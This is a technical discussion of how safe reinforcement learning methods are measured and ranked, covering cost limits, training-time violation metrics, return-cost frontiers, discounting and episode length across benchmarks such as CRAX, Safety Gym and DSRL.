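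A method designed to meet a chance constraint can look overly conservative when judged by its average cost. Suppose episode costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. To keep 95% of episodes at or below 25, a method needs an average cost of about 12, while a method that only has to control the average can let it reach 25. On most tasks the extra cost allows more reward, so the stricter method ranks lower even if it fully meets its own constraint. About half of the other method's episodes exceed 25, far more than the 5% the chance constraint allows.

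Such a mismatch doesn't excuse every poor result. PPO-Sauté aims for almost-sure safety, yet in Tomilin and colleagues' experiments its average cost was within the limit on only three of the eight tasks at the easiest level. On Point Goal its cost was 94.0, close to plain PPO's 100.4. If every episode stays within a limit, the average must too, so a method that exceeds the limit on average also fails the stricter standard, as long as both standards add up costs the same way. PPO-Sauté's safety budget discounts later costs, which may partly explain these results. When Tomilin and colleagues varied that discount on three tasks, one setting gave costs of 84 to 102. Another kept costs well under the limit but left the agent with negative reward on two of the tasks.

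Researchers can also test a different requirement from the one they state. Tomilin and colleagues define a safe policy as one that meets the limit from every starting state, but they measure safety as an average over 128 evaluation episodes. A policy that exceeds the limit from a few starting states could therefore pass the test without meeting the definition.

### The final policy or the whole of training

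Most results tables give the cost of the final policy. That figure depends partly on whether it is measured with the random variation that agents usually add to their actions during training in order to explore. Gronauer gradually reduced this exploration noise to zero and tested the final policies without it. CPO, run without the original version's learned failure predictor, kept to the cost limit on 13 of 16 tasks. According to Gronauer, the earlier Safety Gym experiments kept the noise constant. This may partly explain CPO's poor results there, although Gronauer also tuned each method separately for each task.

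A final-policy figure says nothing about the harm done on the way. Ray and colleagues therefore also measure the **cost rate**, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}.$$

Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was exactly at the limit. Ray and colleagues admit that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that high costs early in a very long run can have little effect on its final cost rate.

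Methods can rank differently by cost rate than by how far their final policies exceed the cost limit. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lag had a cost rate of 0.245 relative to plain PPO, compared with 0.265 for TRPO-Lag, which applies the same kind of multiplier to TRPO, a related algorithm. But TRPO-Lag's final policies exceeded the limit by slightly less and earned more reward. The gaps in both safety measures are small, and Ray and colleagues used only three seeds, so neither method is clearly safer.

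For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use **cumulative violation**, which counts only the cost above the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the measured episode cost after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit over training.

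The two measures disagree about what makes training safe, as three invented runs with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 show.

| Training run | Episode cost, first half | Episode cost, second half | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 25 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Bad start | 50 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0 |

"At the limit" is as safe as "bad start" when measured by cost rate, but as safe as "cautious" when measured by cumulative violation. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every cost because equal sums usually mean equal risk. That makes sense if each unsafe step does some damage. If costs below the limit are acceptable, cumulative violation is the better measure.

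### Violations during training in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS at CRAX's easiest level, with ten seeds each. They measured cumulative violation and reward efficiency, which is the area under the curve of return during training relative to the best final return on the task. A method scores well on reward efficiency if it learns early.

P3O's mean efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID, and it learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It had or tied for the highest violation on every task except Point Circle. No method ever exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, so all the methods tied at zero there, and P3O was strictly the worst on at most five of the eight tasks.

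The final figures for Humanoid Velocity hide a good deal of this:

| Method | Final return | Final cost (limit 25) | Exceeded the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods look safe at the end of training. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned to run. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was more than the limit of 25. Training lasted 500 million steps, or at least 250,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps. If each speeding step has a cost of 1, an average excess of 25 per episode adds up to more than 6 million steps of speeding beyond what the limit allowed, or roughly 26 hours at 0.015 seconds per step.

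Those 26 hours harm nobody in a simulator, so Gronauer's practice of judging only the final policy is reasonable there, but they could be disastrous on a physical robot. Nobody is likely to train a physical robot this way, however, because 500 million steps would take about 87 days of continuous running. The CRAX figures are therefore better evidence of which methods tend to overshoot than of how much harm any of them would do on a real machine.

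PPO-PID had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lag on every CRAX task where either exceeded the limit. Ji and colleagues also found that it entered their "Strongly Unsafe" range less often than PPO-Lag on Safety-Gymnasium. Its designers added terms to damp the multiplier's swings for this purpose.

Every method in these comparisons violated constraints while learning at least one task. All four exceeded the limit noticeably on Point Push and Point Circle, where, as Tomilin and colleagues point out, an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. None of Gronauer's constrained methods completed training without violations, and Gronauer concludes that such methods may be unsuitable when a robot has to obey its constraints at all times. An agent that starts with no knowledge of danger can hardly avoid violations, so a fair test of safe learning probably has to give it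 some knowledge in advance.

### Long violations and short ones

Cost rate and cumulative violation both ignore the order of unsafe steps within an episode. Eight separate one-step entries into a hazard count the same as eight consecutive steps inside it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the long stay does more harm. They also think it teaches the agent less, because short visits to the edge of a hazard show more precisely where the boundary lies.

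Their measure is the **expected maximum consecutive cost steps**, or EMCC. It works on rollouts, which are the batches of episodes that an agent collects between updates to its policy:

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

To calculate EMCC, Eckel and colleagues take the number of steps in each episode's longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. They find the highest of these values among the episodes $\tau$ in each rollout $D$, then average over rollouts. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, because agents explore most at the start. They can also restrict the average to the worst rollouts.

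In the paper's example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. If both episodes last 50 steps, the maximum in the paper's test task, dividing each run by the episode length gives 0.16 and 0.06.

EMCC suits dangers that build up with exposure, such as overheating. It is less suitable for collisions, where a single step can do all the damage. It also does not count how many violations occur, so an episode with one 8-step violation scores the same as an equally long episode with five of them.

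The score also depends on how many episodes a rollout contains. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lag collected at least ten episodes per round of training, while the three other methods collected one. Suppose one episode in ten, at random, contains an unsafe run lasting 40% of the episode, and the rest are safe. If each round counts as one rollout, a method with single-episode rollouts gets an average score of $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. With ten episodes per rollout, the chance that at least one contains an unsafe run is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$, so the average score is about 0.26, more than six times as high for the same behaviour. Grouping every method's episodes into batches of equal size before taking the maximum would remove this distortion.

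## How does the choice of cost limit change which method wins?

The cost limit of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' 2019 Safety Gym experiments, and many later researchers kept it. Tomilin and colleagues made it the default for every CRAX task without explaining the number, and Spoor and colleagues complain that people often set limits arbitrarily. A factory could work out how many collisions it can tolerate, but nothing in a simulated task determines the right limit. A robot that crosses a painted circle in a simulator harms nobody, so a limit of 10 or 50 would be just as defensible.

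Many papers use other limits. Stooke and colleagues kept 25 for the simplest Safety Gym task they tried, in which the Point robot travels to goals. They allowed 50 for the car pressing buttons and for the four-legged Doggo travelling to goals, and 200 for Doggo pressing buttons. A limit of 200 lets Doggo behave unsafely for a fifth of a 1,000-step episode. The experiments in GUARD and *SB-TRPO* use a limit of zero. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, used 5 for speed-limited running in Safety-Gymnasium, and 20, 35 and 40 for the Goal, Push and Button tasks.

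Li and colleagues argue that cost limits should rise with task difficulty, because a single limit tends to be too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight to meet on hard ones. This is sensible, but researchers are then free to choose the limits, and their choices can affect which method wins.

### The return-cost frontier

Knowing how much return an agent can earn at each level of cost helps in judging how demanding a limit is. Spoor and colleagues measured this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four use the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and four are speed-limited running tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

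The researchers held the Lagrange multiplier fixed during training instead of letting it adjust. They trained PPO with 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each and 35 million steps per run, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. Each multiplier gives one point on a graph of return against cost, and a smooth curve through the points approximates the return-cost frontier. Including another 480 runs to compare methods at particular limits, the study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

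The slope of the frontier, $dR/dC$, is the extra return available for each extra unit of allowed cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter limit removes a lot of return, and Spoor and colleagues call such a limit restrictive. Where it is flat, the agent can become safer almost for free. They pick out three shapes:

- On Point Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and flatter beyond.
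- On Point Button, the slope stays roughly the same throughout.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

On Hopper, raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 barely changed PPO-Lag's return, which went from 1,682.52 to 1,682.93. Its cost rose from about 25 to 358, meaning the robot spent about 333 more steps per episode over the speed limit. On Point Goal, by contrast, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased PPO-Lag's return from 6.62 to 22.83, or roughly one unit of return for each unit of cost.

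The slope also has a simple connection to the multiplier. With a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the agent maximises $R(C) - \lambda C$ along the frontier. At the best point the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda.$$

The multiplier is therefore the amount of return that the agent must gain to justify one more unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues rescale the reward and cost gradients to equal size at $\lambda = 1$, so their multipliers are not slopes in the units of the graph. The multiplier needed to reach a cost of 25 ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button, so the same limit can require a much stronger penalty on one task than on another.

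Comparing slopes between tasks is risky. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the running tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their frontiers are steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to the scale of the numbers. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make the slope 100 times steeper without changing the best policy at any limit. The share of return lost is a better guide, and by that measure the navigation tasks are more restrictive. PPO-Lag lost 71% of its return on Goal, 87% on Push and 92% on Button when the limit fell from 25 to 10, but never more than about 8% on the running tasks when it fell from 400 to 25.

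The Hopper curve also can't be the true frontier. If two policies are on the true frontier, tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between them can achieve the average return and cost of any point on the straight line between them, so the frontier never lies below that line. The Hopper curve flattens and then steepens, so part of it does lie below such a line. The measured curve therefore reflects what PPO happened to find, and perhaps the smoothing, rather than the best that any agent could do.

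The trade-off curve can also depend on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on Point Circle with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues found that SAC, which reuses old experience during training, had a worse trade-off than PPO.

### Different limits, different winners

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier, each at two limits per task. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID adjust it during training. The third fixes it at the value the frontier gives for each limit, which is impractical because finding that value took 250 runs per task. Each winner below is the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit.

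| Task | Tighter limit | Winner | Looser limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | Fixed | 25 | PPO-PID |
| Point Goal | 10 | PPO-Lag | 25 | None feasible |
| Point Button | 10 | PPO-Lag | 25 | PPO-PID |
| Point Push | 10 | PPO-Lag | 25 | PPO-PID |
| Hopper | 25 | PPO-Lag | 400 | PPO-PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | PPO-Lag | 400 | PPO-Lag |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | PPO-PID | 400 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | PPO-PID | 400 | PPO-Lag |

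Walker2d is the only task with the same winner at both limits. PPO-Lag wins five of the eight tasks at the tighter limits, but only two at the looser ones, where PPO-PID wins four. Someone who tested only one set of limits would therefore recommend a different method depending on which set they chose.

The full figures for Point Circle and Hopper, with standard deviations across seeds, make this look less decisive.

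| Task and limit | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, 10 | **Fixed** | 43.42 ± 3.35 | 3.91 ± 2.60 |
| | PPO-Lag | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 9.61 ± 2.43 |
| | PPO-PID | 41.30 ± 5.06 | 4.10 ± 4.02 |
| Point Circle, 25 | Fixed | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
| | PPO-Lag | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 19.94 ± 7.73 |
| | **PPO-PID** | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| Hopper, 25 | Fixed | 1,292 ± 604 | 6.31 ± 6.25 |
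| | **PPO-Lag** | 1,683 ± 38 | 24.54 ± 6.23 |
| | PPO-PID | 1,444 ± 510 | 26.56 ± 15.69 |
| Hopper, 400 | Fixed | 1,980 ± 623 | 428.91 ± 198.81 |
| | PPO-Lag | 1,683 ± 141 | 357.75 ± 35.00 |
| | **PPO-PID** | 1,713 ± 160 | 347.49 ± 44.96 |

On Hopper with a cost limit of 400, PPO-PID beats PPO-Lag by about 30 points of return, but with ten seeds and this much spread, the standard error of that gap (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone) is about 67. On Point Circle with a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier leads PPO-Lag by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. On Point Circle with a limit of 25, PPO-PID's lead over the fixed multiplier is better supported, at about twice its standard error, but the fixed multiplier missed its target there, producing a cost of only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute the miss to smoothing in the estimated frontier.

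Winners would also change often if the limit made no difference. If the three methods were equally good and chance picked each winner, the winner would differ between the two limits on two thirds of tasks on average, or about five of the seven tasks that have a winner at both. The table has six changes, and chance alone would produce six or more about a quarter of the time.

The study therefore shows that the usual kind of ranking, made at one limit with ten seeds, often changes when the limit changes. It gives much weaker evidence that particular methods suit steep or flat parts of a frontier. Some individual failures are clear, such as PPO-PID's on Point Goal, where its cost was nearly three times the limit of 10, far too high to be due to chance. Tuning may still explain that failure, because Spoor and colleagues ran PPO-PID with a single set of control gains and its derivative term switched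 off.

All three methods the study compares are versions of one algorithm. It doesn't show whether the ranking of FOCOPS, P3O and CPO changes with the cost limit.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at two or more cost limits, including one from a steep part of the frontier and one from a flatter part.

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Point Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Point Goal | 15 and 40 |
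| Point Button | 50 and 150 |
| Point Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

The list does not include the usual limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues had compared the three methods at only five of these 17 combinations of task and limit, so the list is a proposal based on the shape of the curves. Some of the higher limits may be useful for telling algorithms apart, but few people would accept them as safety requirements. A limit of 400, for example, lets the Ant break its speed limit for 40% of a 1,000-step episode.

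### Limits that are too tight or too loose

Li and colleagues compared four methods, first with a different cost limit for each task and then with a limit of 20 for every task. Their own method, PbCRL, learns a cost function from judgements about which of two trajectories is safer and whether each is safe, without access to the true cost function. In these experiments, a program supplied the judgements in place of people. RLSF and PPO-BT also learn from such judgements, while PPO-Lag trained on the true cost. The table gives the returns on the two hardest tasks.

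| Task | Limit | PPO-Lag | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 3.20 | 1.07 | 4.09 |
| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 8.73 | −2.01 | 9.01 |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 1.78 | −2.73 | 1.97 |

Li and colleagues describe the returns at a cost limit of 20 as near zero and the methods as indistinguishable. This is roughly true of the returns for PPO-Lag, PbCRL and PPO-BT, which ended within a point of one another on both tasks. RLSF was already doing badly at the looser limits. But a limit that is too tight for good performance can still show which methods exceed it. PPO-BT had a cost of 28.21 on Push and 25.72 on Button, while PPO-Lag stayed below 20 on both.

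Changing the limit also changes which of the three methods that learn the cost wins, if a method must strictly meet the limit to win. On HalfCheetah and Push, PbCRL wins at the task's own limit and RLSF wins at 20. On Walker2d, PPO-BT wins at 5 and PbCRL wins at 20. In all three cases, the original winner loses at 20 because its cost is over the limit, though by less than 1. Li and colleagues give no spreads for the runs at 20, but with margins this small, these reversals could easily be noise.

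A limit can also be so loose that it has no effect. It is binding only if an agent trained on reward alone would break it, and researchers can check this by training such an agent. Stooke and colleagues did this for their four main tasks and found that plain PPO broke every limit they used.

In CRAX, the cost limit of 25 is sometimes too loose to bind. Plain PPO had a cost of 20.2 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height and 15.0 on the easiest level of Walker Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the limit does not bind on either of these levels, so differences between methods there concern reward alone. In their results, it also does not bind on the second level of Walker Pathway, where plain PPO had a cost of 21.8.

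Plain PPO even wins two of the 24 comparisons in CRAX's summary of results, the second level of Walker Pathway and the easiest level of Humanoid Height. On the Humanoid level, it earned 5,230, while PPO-Lag earned 2,793 and P3O earned 2,329. Both constrained methods gave up about half the return to satisfy a limit that plain PPO met without enforcing it.

Humanoid Height is also the clearest example of the limit deciding the winner. PPO wins at the limit of 25 that Tomilin and colleagues chose, but at a limit of 20 its cost of 20.2 would have made it infeasible, and another method would have won. PPO never uses the limit, so retraining it at 20 would not change its result.

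Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for one method, PPO-Lag, training it at 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it, as expected if the frontier flattens as cost rises. They report that PPO-Lag earns less reward at tighter limits on all tasks, which is puzzling for Humanoid Height. With a limit of 25, its cost there was already between 5.5 and 6.4 at every difficulty level, so a limit of 15 should have changed little. Because they didn't do this for other methods, we can't tell from this experiment whether the ranking of methods changes with the limit.

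### A tenth of a step over the limit

On the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Under the strict cut-off that Ray and colleagues proposed, FOCOPS counts as unsafe, so PPO-Lag wins.

The difference in cost is well within the noise. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that with ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval on Point Goal extends about 5% either side of the mean. That figure averages over methods and both return and cost, so it is only a rough guide to FOCOPS's cost. Still, 5% of 25 is 1.25, more than ten times the 0.1 by which FOCOPS missed the limit. The 2.9 gap in return is probably real, since intervals of 5% would put its uncertainty at about 2.5.

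Tomilin and colleagues also reran both methods with the same settings while testing the effects of other settings, which provides a useful check.

| Runs | FOCOPS return | FOCOPS cost | PPO-Lag return | PPO-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds, 500 million steps | 37.2 | 25.1 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Three seeds, 500 million steps | 37.2 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| Three seeds, 300 million steps | 36.8 | 24.8 | 33.9 | 23.8 |

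FOCOPS leads by nearly 3 points of return every time, but its cost is sometimes above the limit and sometimes below it. It would have won outright in the shortest runs.

A rough estimate of the trade-off between return and cost leads to the same conclusion. On this task, a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward earned a return of 27.1 at a cost of 10.2. Comparing that result with PPO-Lag's gives about half a point of return per unit of cost. At that rate, lowering FOCOPS's cost from 25.1 to 24.9 might reduce its return by 0.1 points, which would still leave it far ahead.

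These near misses affect the overall count of wins. On CRAX's easiest level, PPO-Lag has two wins and FOCOPS has one, but if FOCOPS's cost on Point Goal were slightly more than 0.1 lower, FOCOPS would have two and PPO-Lag one. On the hardest level of Reacher Reach, CRPO earned 140.0 at a cost that rounds to 25.0, and FOCOPS earned 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe only if its cost is below 25, so FOCOPS wins. The standard definition of a CMDP also permits a cost of exactly 25.

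Near misses are common on tasks where more cost brings more return. Maximizing reward raises cost until the multiplier's penalty offsets the gain, so the average settles close to the limit, and small fluctuations determine whether it ends up above or below. In the experiments with task-specific limits by Li and colleagues, PPO-Lag slightly exceeded the limit on three of six tasks, with costs of 5.03 against a limit of 5, 20.70 against 20, and 36.17 against 35. A strict cut-off would count these three results as failures, but Li and colleagues describe PPO-Lag as satisfying the constraints and use it as the standard for the other methods to approach.

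More seeds can help establish that a method violates the cost limit, but somebody still has to decide whether a small violation matters. On Point Goal with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured costs of 25.48 for the fixed multiplier, 25.52 for PPO-Lag and 30.84 for PPO-PID. All three exceed the limit, so none of them wins. PPO-Lag's violation is almost certainly real, because its cost varied so little between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.56), but it amounts to half an unsafe step in an episode of 1,000 steps.

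A good argument for a strict rule is that it stops a method from winning by trading small violations for extra reward. A tolerance of one unit would only move the sharp cutoff from 25 to 26. Confidence intervals for both return and cost are more helpful, because they show when a method's cost could be on either side of the limit.

Another response is to train with a stricter limit than the true one, an idea that Spoor and colleagues raise as an open question. On Hopper with a limit of 25, PPO-Lag has an average cost of 24.54, with a standard deviation of 6.23 between runs. If those costs follow a bell curve, 47% of runs exceed the limit, and cutting that to 5% would require an average of about 15. Li and colleagues trained PPO-BT with limits of 18, 15 and 10 on the Goal task, where the true limit was 20. This reduced its cost, but they judged the balance of return and cost worse than PbCRL's.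 The practice also makes papers harder to compare, because "a limit of 25" may mean the limit used for training in one paper and the limit used for evaluation in another.

### Testing at several limits

Testing at several cost limits reduces the risk of being misled by one. Stooke and colleagues compared PPO-Lag with and without a proportional control term on a task where the Doggo robot presses buttons, using limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The term damped the swings in cost at all four limits. This is more convincing than a result at one limit, even though they plotted individual runs.

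Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made several limits part of the standard test for DSRL, their benchmark for offline learning. They evaluate each algorithm on each dataset at three limits with three seeds. To put the results on one scale, they divide the cost $C$ by the limit $\kappa$:

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}.$$

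The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the policy is exactly at its cost limit, and a score of 2 means it incurs about twice the permitted cost. An algorithm counts as safe if the average of its three scores is below 1.

The division makes it possible to combine limits, but the averaging can hide a failure at one of them. Here is an invented example with limits of 10, 25 and 50, ignoring $\epsilon$:

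| Algorithm | Cost at 10 | Cost at 25 | Cost at 50 | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the limit | 9 | 24 | 48 | 0.90, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ignores the limit | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.60, 0.64, 0.32 | 0.85 |

The first algorithm meets all three cost limits. The second looks safer, even though it behaves the same way at every limit and exceeds the strictest by 60%.

Something similar may have happened in DSRL itself. One of its baselines, BC-All, imitates all the recorded behaviour, safe or not, and ignores the limit. Its average score on the easier Point Goal task was 0.95, so it counts as safe. If each limit were twice the one before, a policy with a constant cost and that average would have scored about 1.63 at the strictest limit, 0.81 at the middle one and 0.41 at the loosest.

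The average also gives extra weight to strict limits. Five units of excess cost add 0.5 to the score at a limit of 10 but only 0.1 at a limit of 50. This weighting may be reasonable if strict limits protect against worse harm, but the choice affects the ranking. At a limit of zero, the score depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$. One unit of cost gives a score of 11 when $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 2 when $\epsilon = 1$.

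Even when scores are averaged across tasks, a small difference in cost can decide whether an algorithm counts as safe. Of the seven algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested on DSRL's Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT had the highest average reward, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the best recorded return. It counts as unsafe because its average cost score was 1.01, just above the limit of 1. The only algorithm that counts as safe is BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe recordings and had an average reward of 0.27.

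Testing at several cost limits also requires more training for most algorithms. Liu and colleagues say that only methods like CDT, which treat decisions as a sequence to predict, can adapt effectively to a new limit without substantial retraining. Once the runs are done, though, reporting the result at each limit only makes the table longer, and it lets readers see whether an algorithm wins at every limit or only at loose ones.

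## What do episode length, discounting and training budget do to the numbers?

A limit on episode cost gets stricter as episodes get longer. Tomilin and colleagues apply a limit of 25 to every CRAX task, but an episode can last anywhere from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, the limit allows these shares of unsafe steps:

| Steps per episode | CRAX tasks | Unsafe steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
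| 200 | Reach | 12.5% |
| 500 | Lift | 5% |
| 1,000 | Goal, Circle, Height | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | Push, Pathway, Velocity | 1.25% |

The percentages hold only for unit costs, which several CRAX tasks do not use.

Episode length also distorts comparisons of raw cost between tasks. At the easiest level, plain PPO had an episode cost of 228 on Point Push, 100 on Point Goal and 85 on Reacher Reach, which makes Push look the most dangerous and Reach the least. Per step, the costs are 0.11, 0.10 and 0.42, so Push and Goal are about equal and Reach is roughly four times as high.

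A limit per step would remove this dependence on length. Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 in 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which would allow a cost of 5 in 200 steps and 50 in 2,000. A rate suits tasks like Goal, where the robot keeps receiving new goals until time runs out and the episode length is arbitrary. A total makes more sense when an episode is a complete job, such as a surgical operation, because the patient cares about the total number of mistakes, not their rate.

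Shortening the episode without lowering the cost limit loosens the constraint. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar limit of 25 on two tasks in which a robot must get past obstacles to a goal, but its episodes last 200 steps. If each violation has a cost of 1, this allows five times as many violations per step as Ray and colleagues allowed.

### Discounted limits and plain sums

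Much of the theory of safe RL gives less weight to later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounted costs and call this the most widely adopted approach, but the costs they report are undiscounted sums.

The difference is large. For a robot that violates at a constant rate $p$, with unit costs, the discounted sum and the plain sum over 1,000 steps are

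$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t\,p \approx 100p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{999} p = 1{,}000p.$$

A limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 if it applies to the plain sum, but 250 if it applies to the discounted sum. The discounted limit would have to be 2.5 to be equally strict.

Discounted cost also depends on when violations occur. Suppose a robot commits no violations for 138 steps and then one on each of the remaining 862. Its discounted cost is just under 25, so it meets a discounted limit of 25 even though its undiscounted episode cost is 862.

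The main libraries seem to apply the limit to the undiscounted sum of costs. OmniSafe's code for PPO-Lag adjusts the multiplier using the logged episode cost, and OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation gives the same rule. SafePO compares the total cost of recent episodes with a limit of 25, while its learner uses a discount factor of 0.99. The undiscounted total therefore determines how heavy the penalty is, and discounted estimates determine which actions are penalized. Discounting hardly matters for a hazard a few steps away, but an action that causes harm 500 steps later is penalized less than 1% as much as it would be without discounting.

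CRAX divides the limit by the episode length and uses this per-step limit to update multipliers and penalties. The exception is PPO-Sauté, whose safety budget uses a discount factor of 0.99. If the code applies a budget of 25 to the discounted sum, the limit would be too loose to bind on most tasks. The table shows plain PPO's estimated discounted cost on the six tasks where its undiscounted cost exceeds 25. The estimates assume full-length episodes with costs spread evenly.

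| Task (easiest level) | Steps | PPO's cost | PPO's discounted cost (estimate) | PPO-Sauté's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 45.0 | 4.5 | 46.0 |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 100.4 | 10.0 | 94.0 |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 227.7 | 11.4 | 244.3 |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 49.8 |
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 84.8 | 36.7 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 1,153.0 | 57.7 | 480.5 |

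A discounted limit of 25 would bind only on Reacher Reach and Humanoid Velocity, the only two tasks where PPO-Sauté reduced cost sharply. Its cost on Humanoid Velocity is 0.24 per step, or about 24 after discounting, just under the limit. The pattern also holds on Point Goal with a discount factor of 0.999, where plain PPO's discounted cost would be about 63, so the limit would bind, and PPO-Sauté's cost fell to 0.2. Six tasks and a rough estimate can't prove the explanation, but they suggest that PPO-Sauté may have been satisfying a much looser limit than the one used to evaluate it.

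### A method for fixed-length episodes

Discounting over an infinite horizon also does not account for the end of the episode. A robot with ten steps left may have time to reach one more goal only by cutting through a hazard, whereas with 500 steps left it has time to go around. The best policy for a fixed-length episode can therefore depend on the time step.

Agnihotri and colleagues designed e-COP to constrain the undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed number of steps. It updates the policy by working backwards from the last step. They compared it with seven other methods on eight tasks, using five runs per method. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, e-COP had the highest return on five tasks, and FOCOPS, P3O and PPO-Lag each had the highest on one.

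The e-COP paper reports each rival at the discount factor that suited it best, which is fair to the rivals. But the comparison doesn't show how much of e-COP's advantage comes from its treatment of time, because the method also has a damping term that starts to penalise cost before the agent reaches the limit. Letting the weight of that term adapt during training raised the return on one task from 48.2 to 58.6, so damping could explain a good part of e-COP's advantage.

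### When an episode ends early

A fall ends the episode in CRAX's walking tasks, so a robot that falls can look safer than one that stays upright. Suppose one humanoid breaks the speed limit on 5% of its steps and falls after 400 steps, while another breaks it on 1.5% of its steps and stays upright for all 2,000. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, the first has an episode cost of 20 and the second has 30. With a cost limit of 25, only the humanoid that falls counts as safe, although it breaks the speed limit at more than three times the rate.

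This problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Ray and colleagues, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues also fixed the episode length on their two goal-reaching tasks, by making it impossible for the robot to reach the goal before time runs out. Even in CRAX, HalfCheetah and Reacher episodes never end early, so those robots can't lower their cost by falling.

OmniSafe's learning code can make falling more attractive to the agent. When an episode runs out of time, the code adds an estimate of the cost that would have followed. When an episode ends for another reason, such as a fall, it adds nothing, so a fall cancels all future cost. A fall also cancels future reward, which usually deters the agent. But if the multiplier on cost is so high that the expected penalty outweighs the expected reward, falling becomes the better choice.

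Measuring cost per step closes this loophole, but training can then enforce a different limit from the one in the results table. CRAX's per-step limit for Humanoid Velocity is 0.0125. If the code compares that figure with the average cost per step, the humanoid that falls after 400 steps is at four times the limit during training, even though its episode cost of 20 is below the limit of 25 per episode. The agent could then become much more cautious than the episode limit requires. This might help explain why PPO-Lag's cost on Humanoid Height was only 6.4, and average episode lengths would show whether it does.

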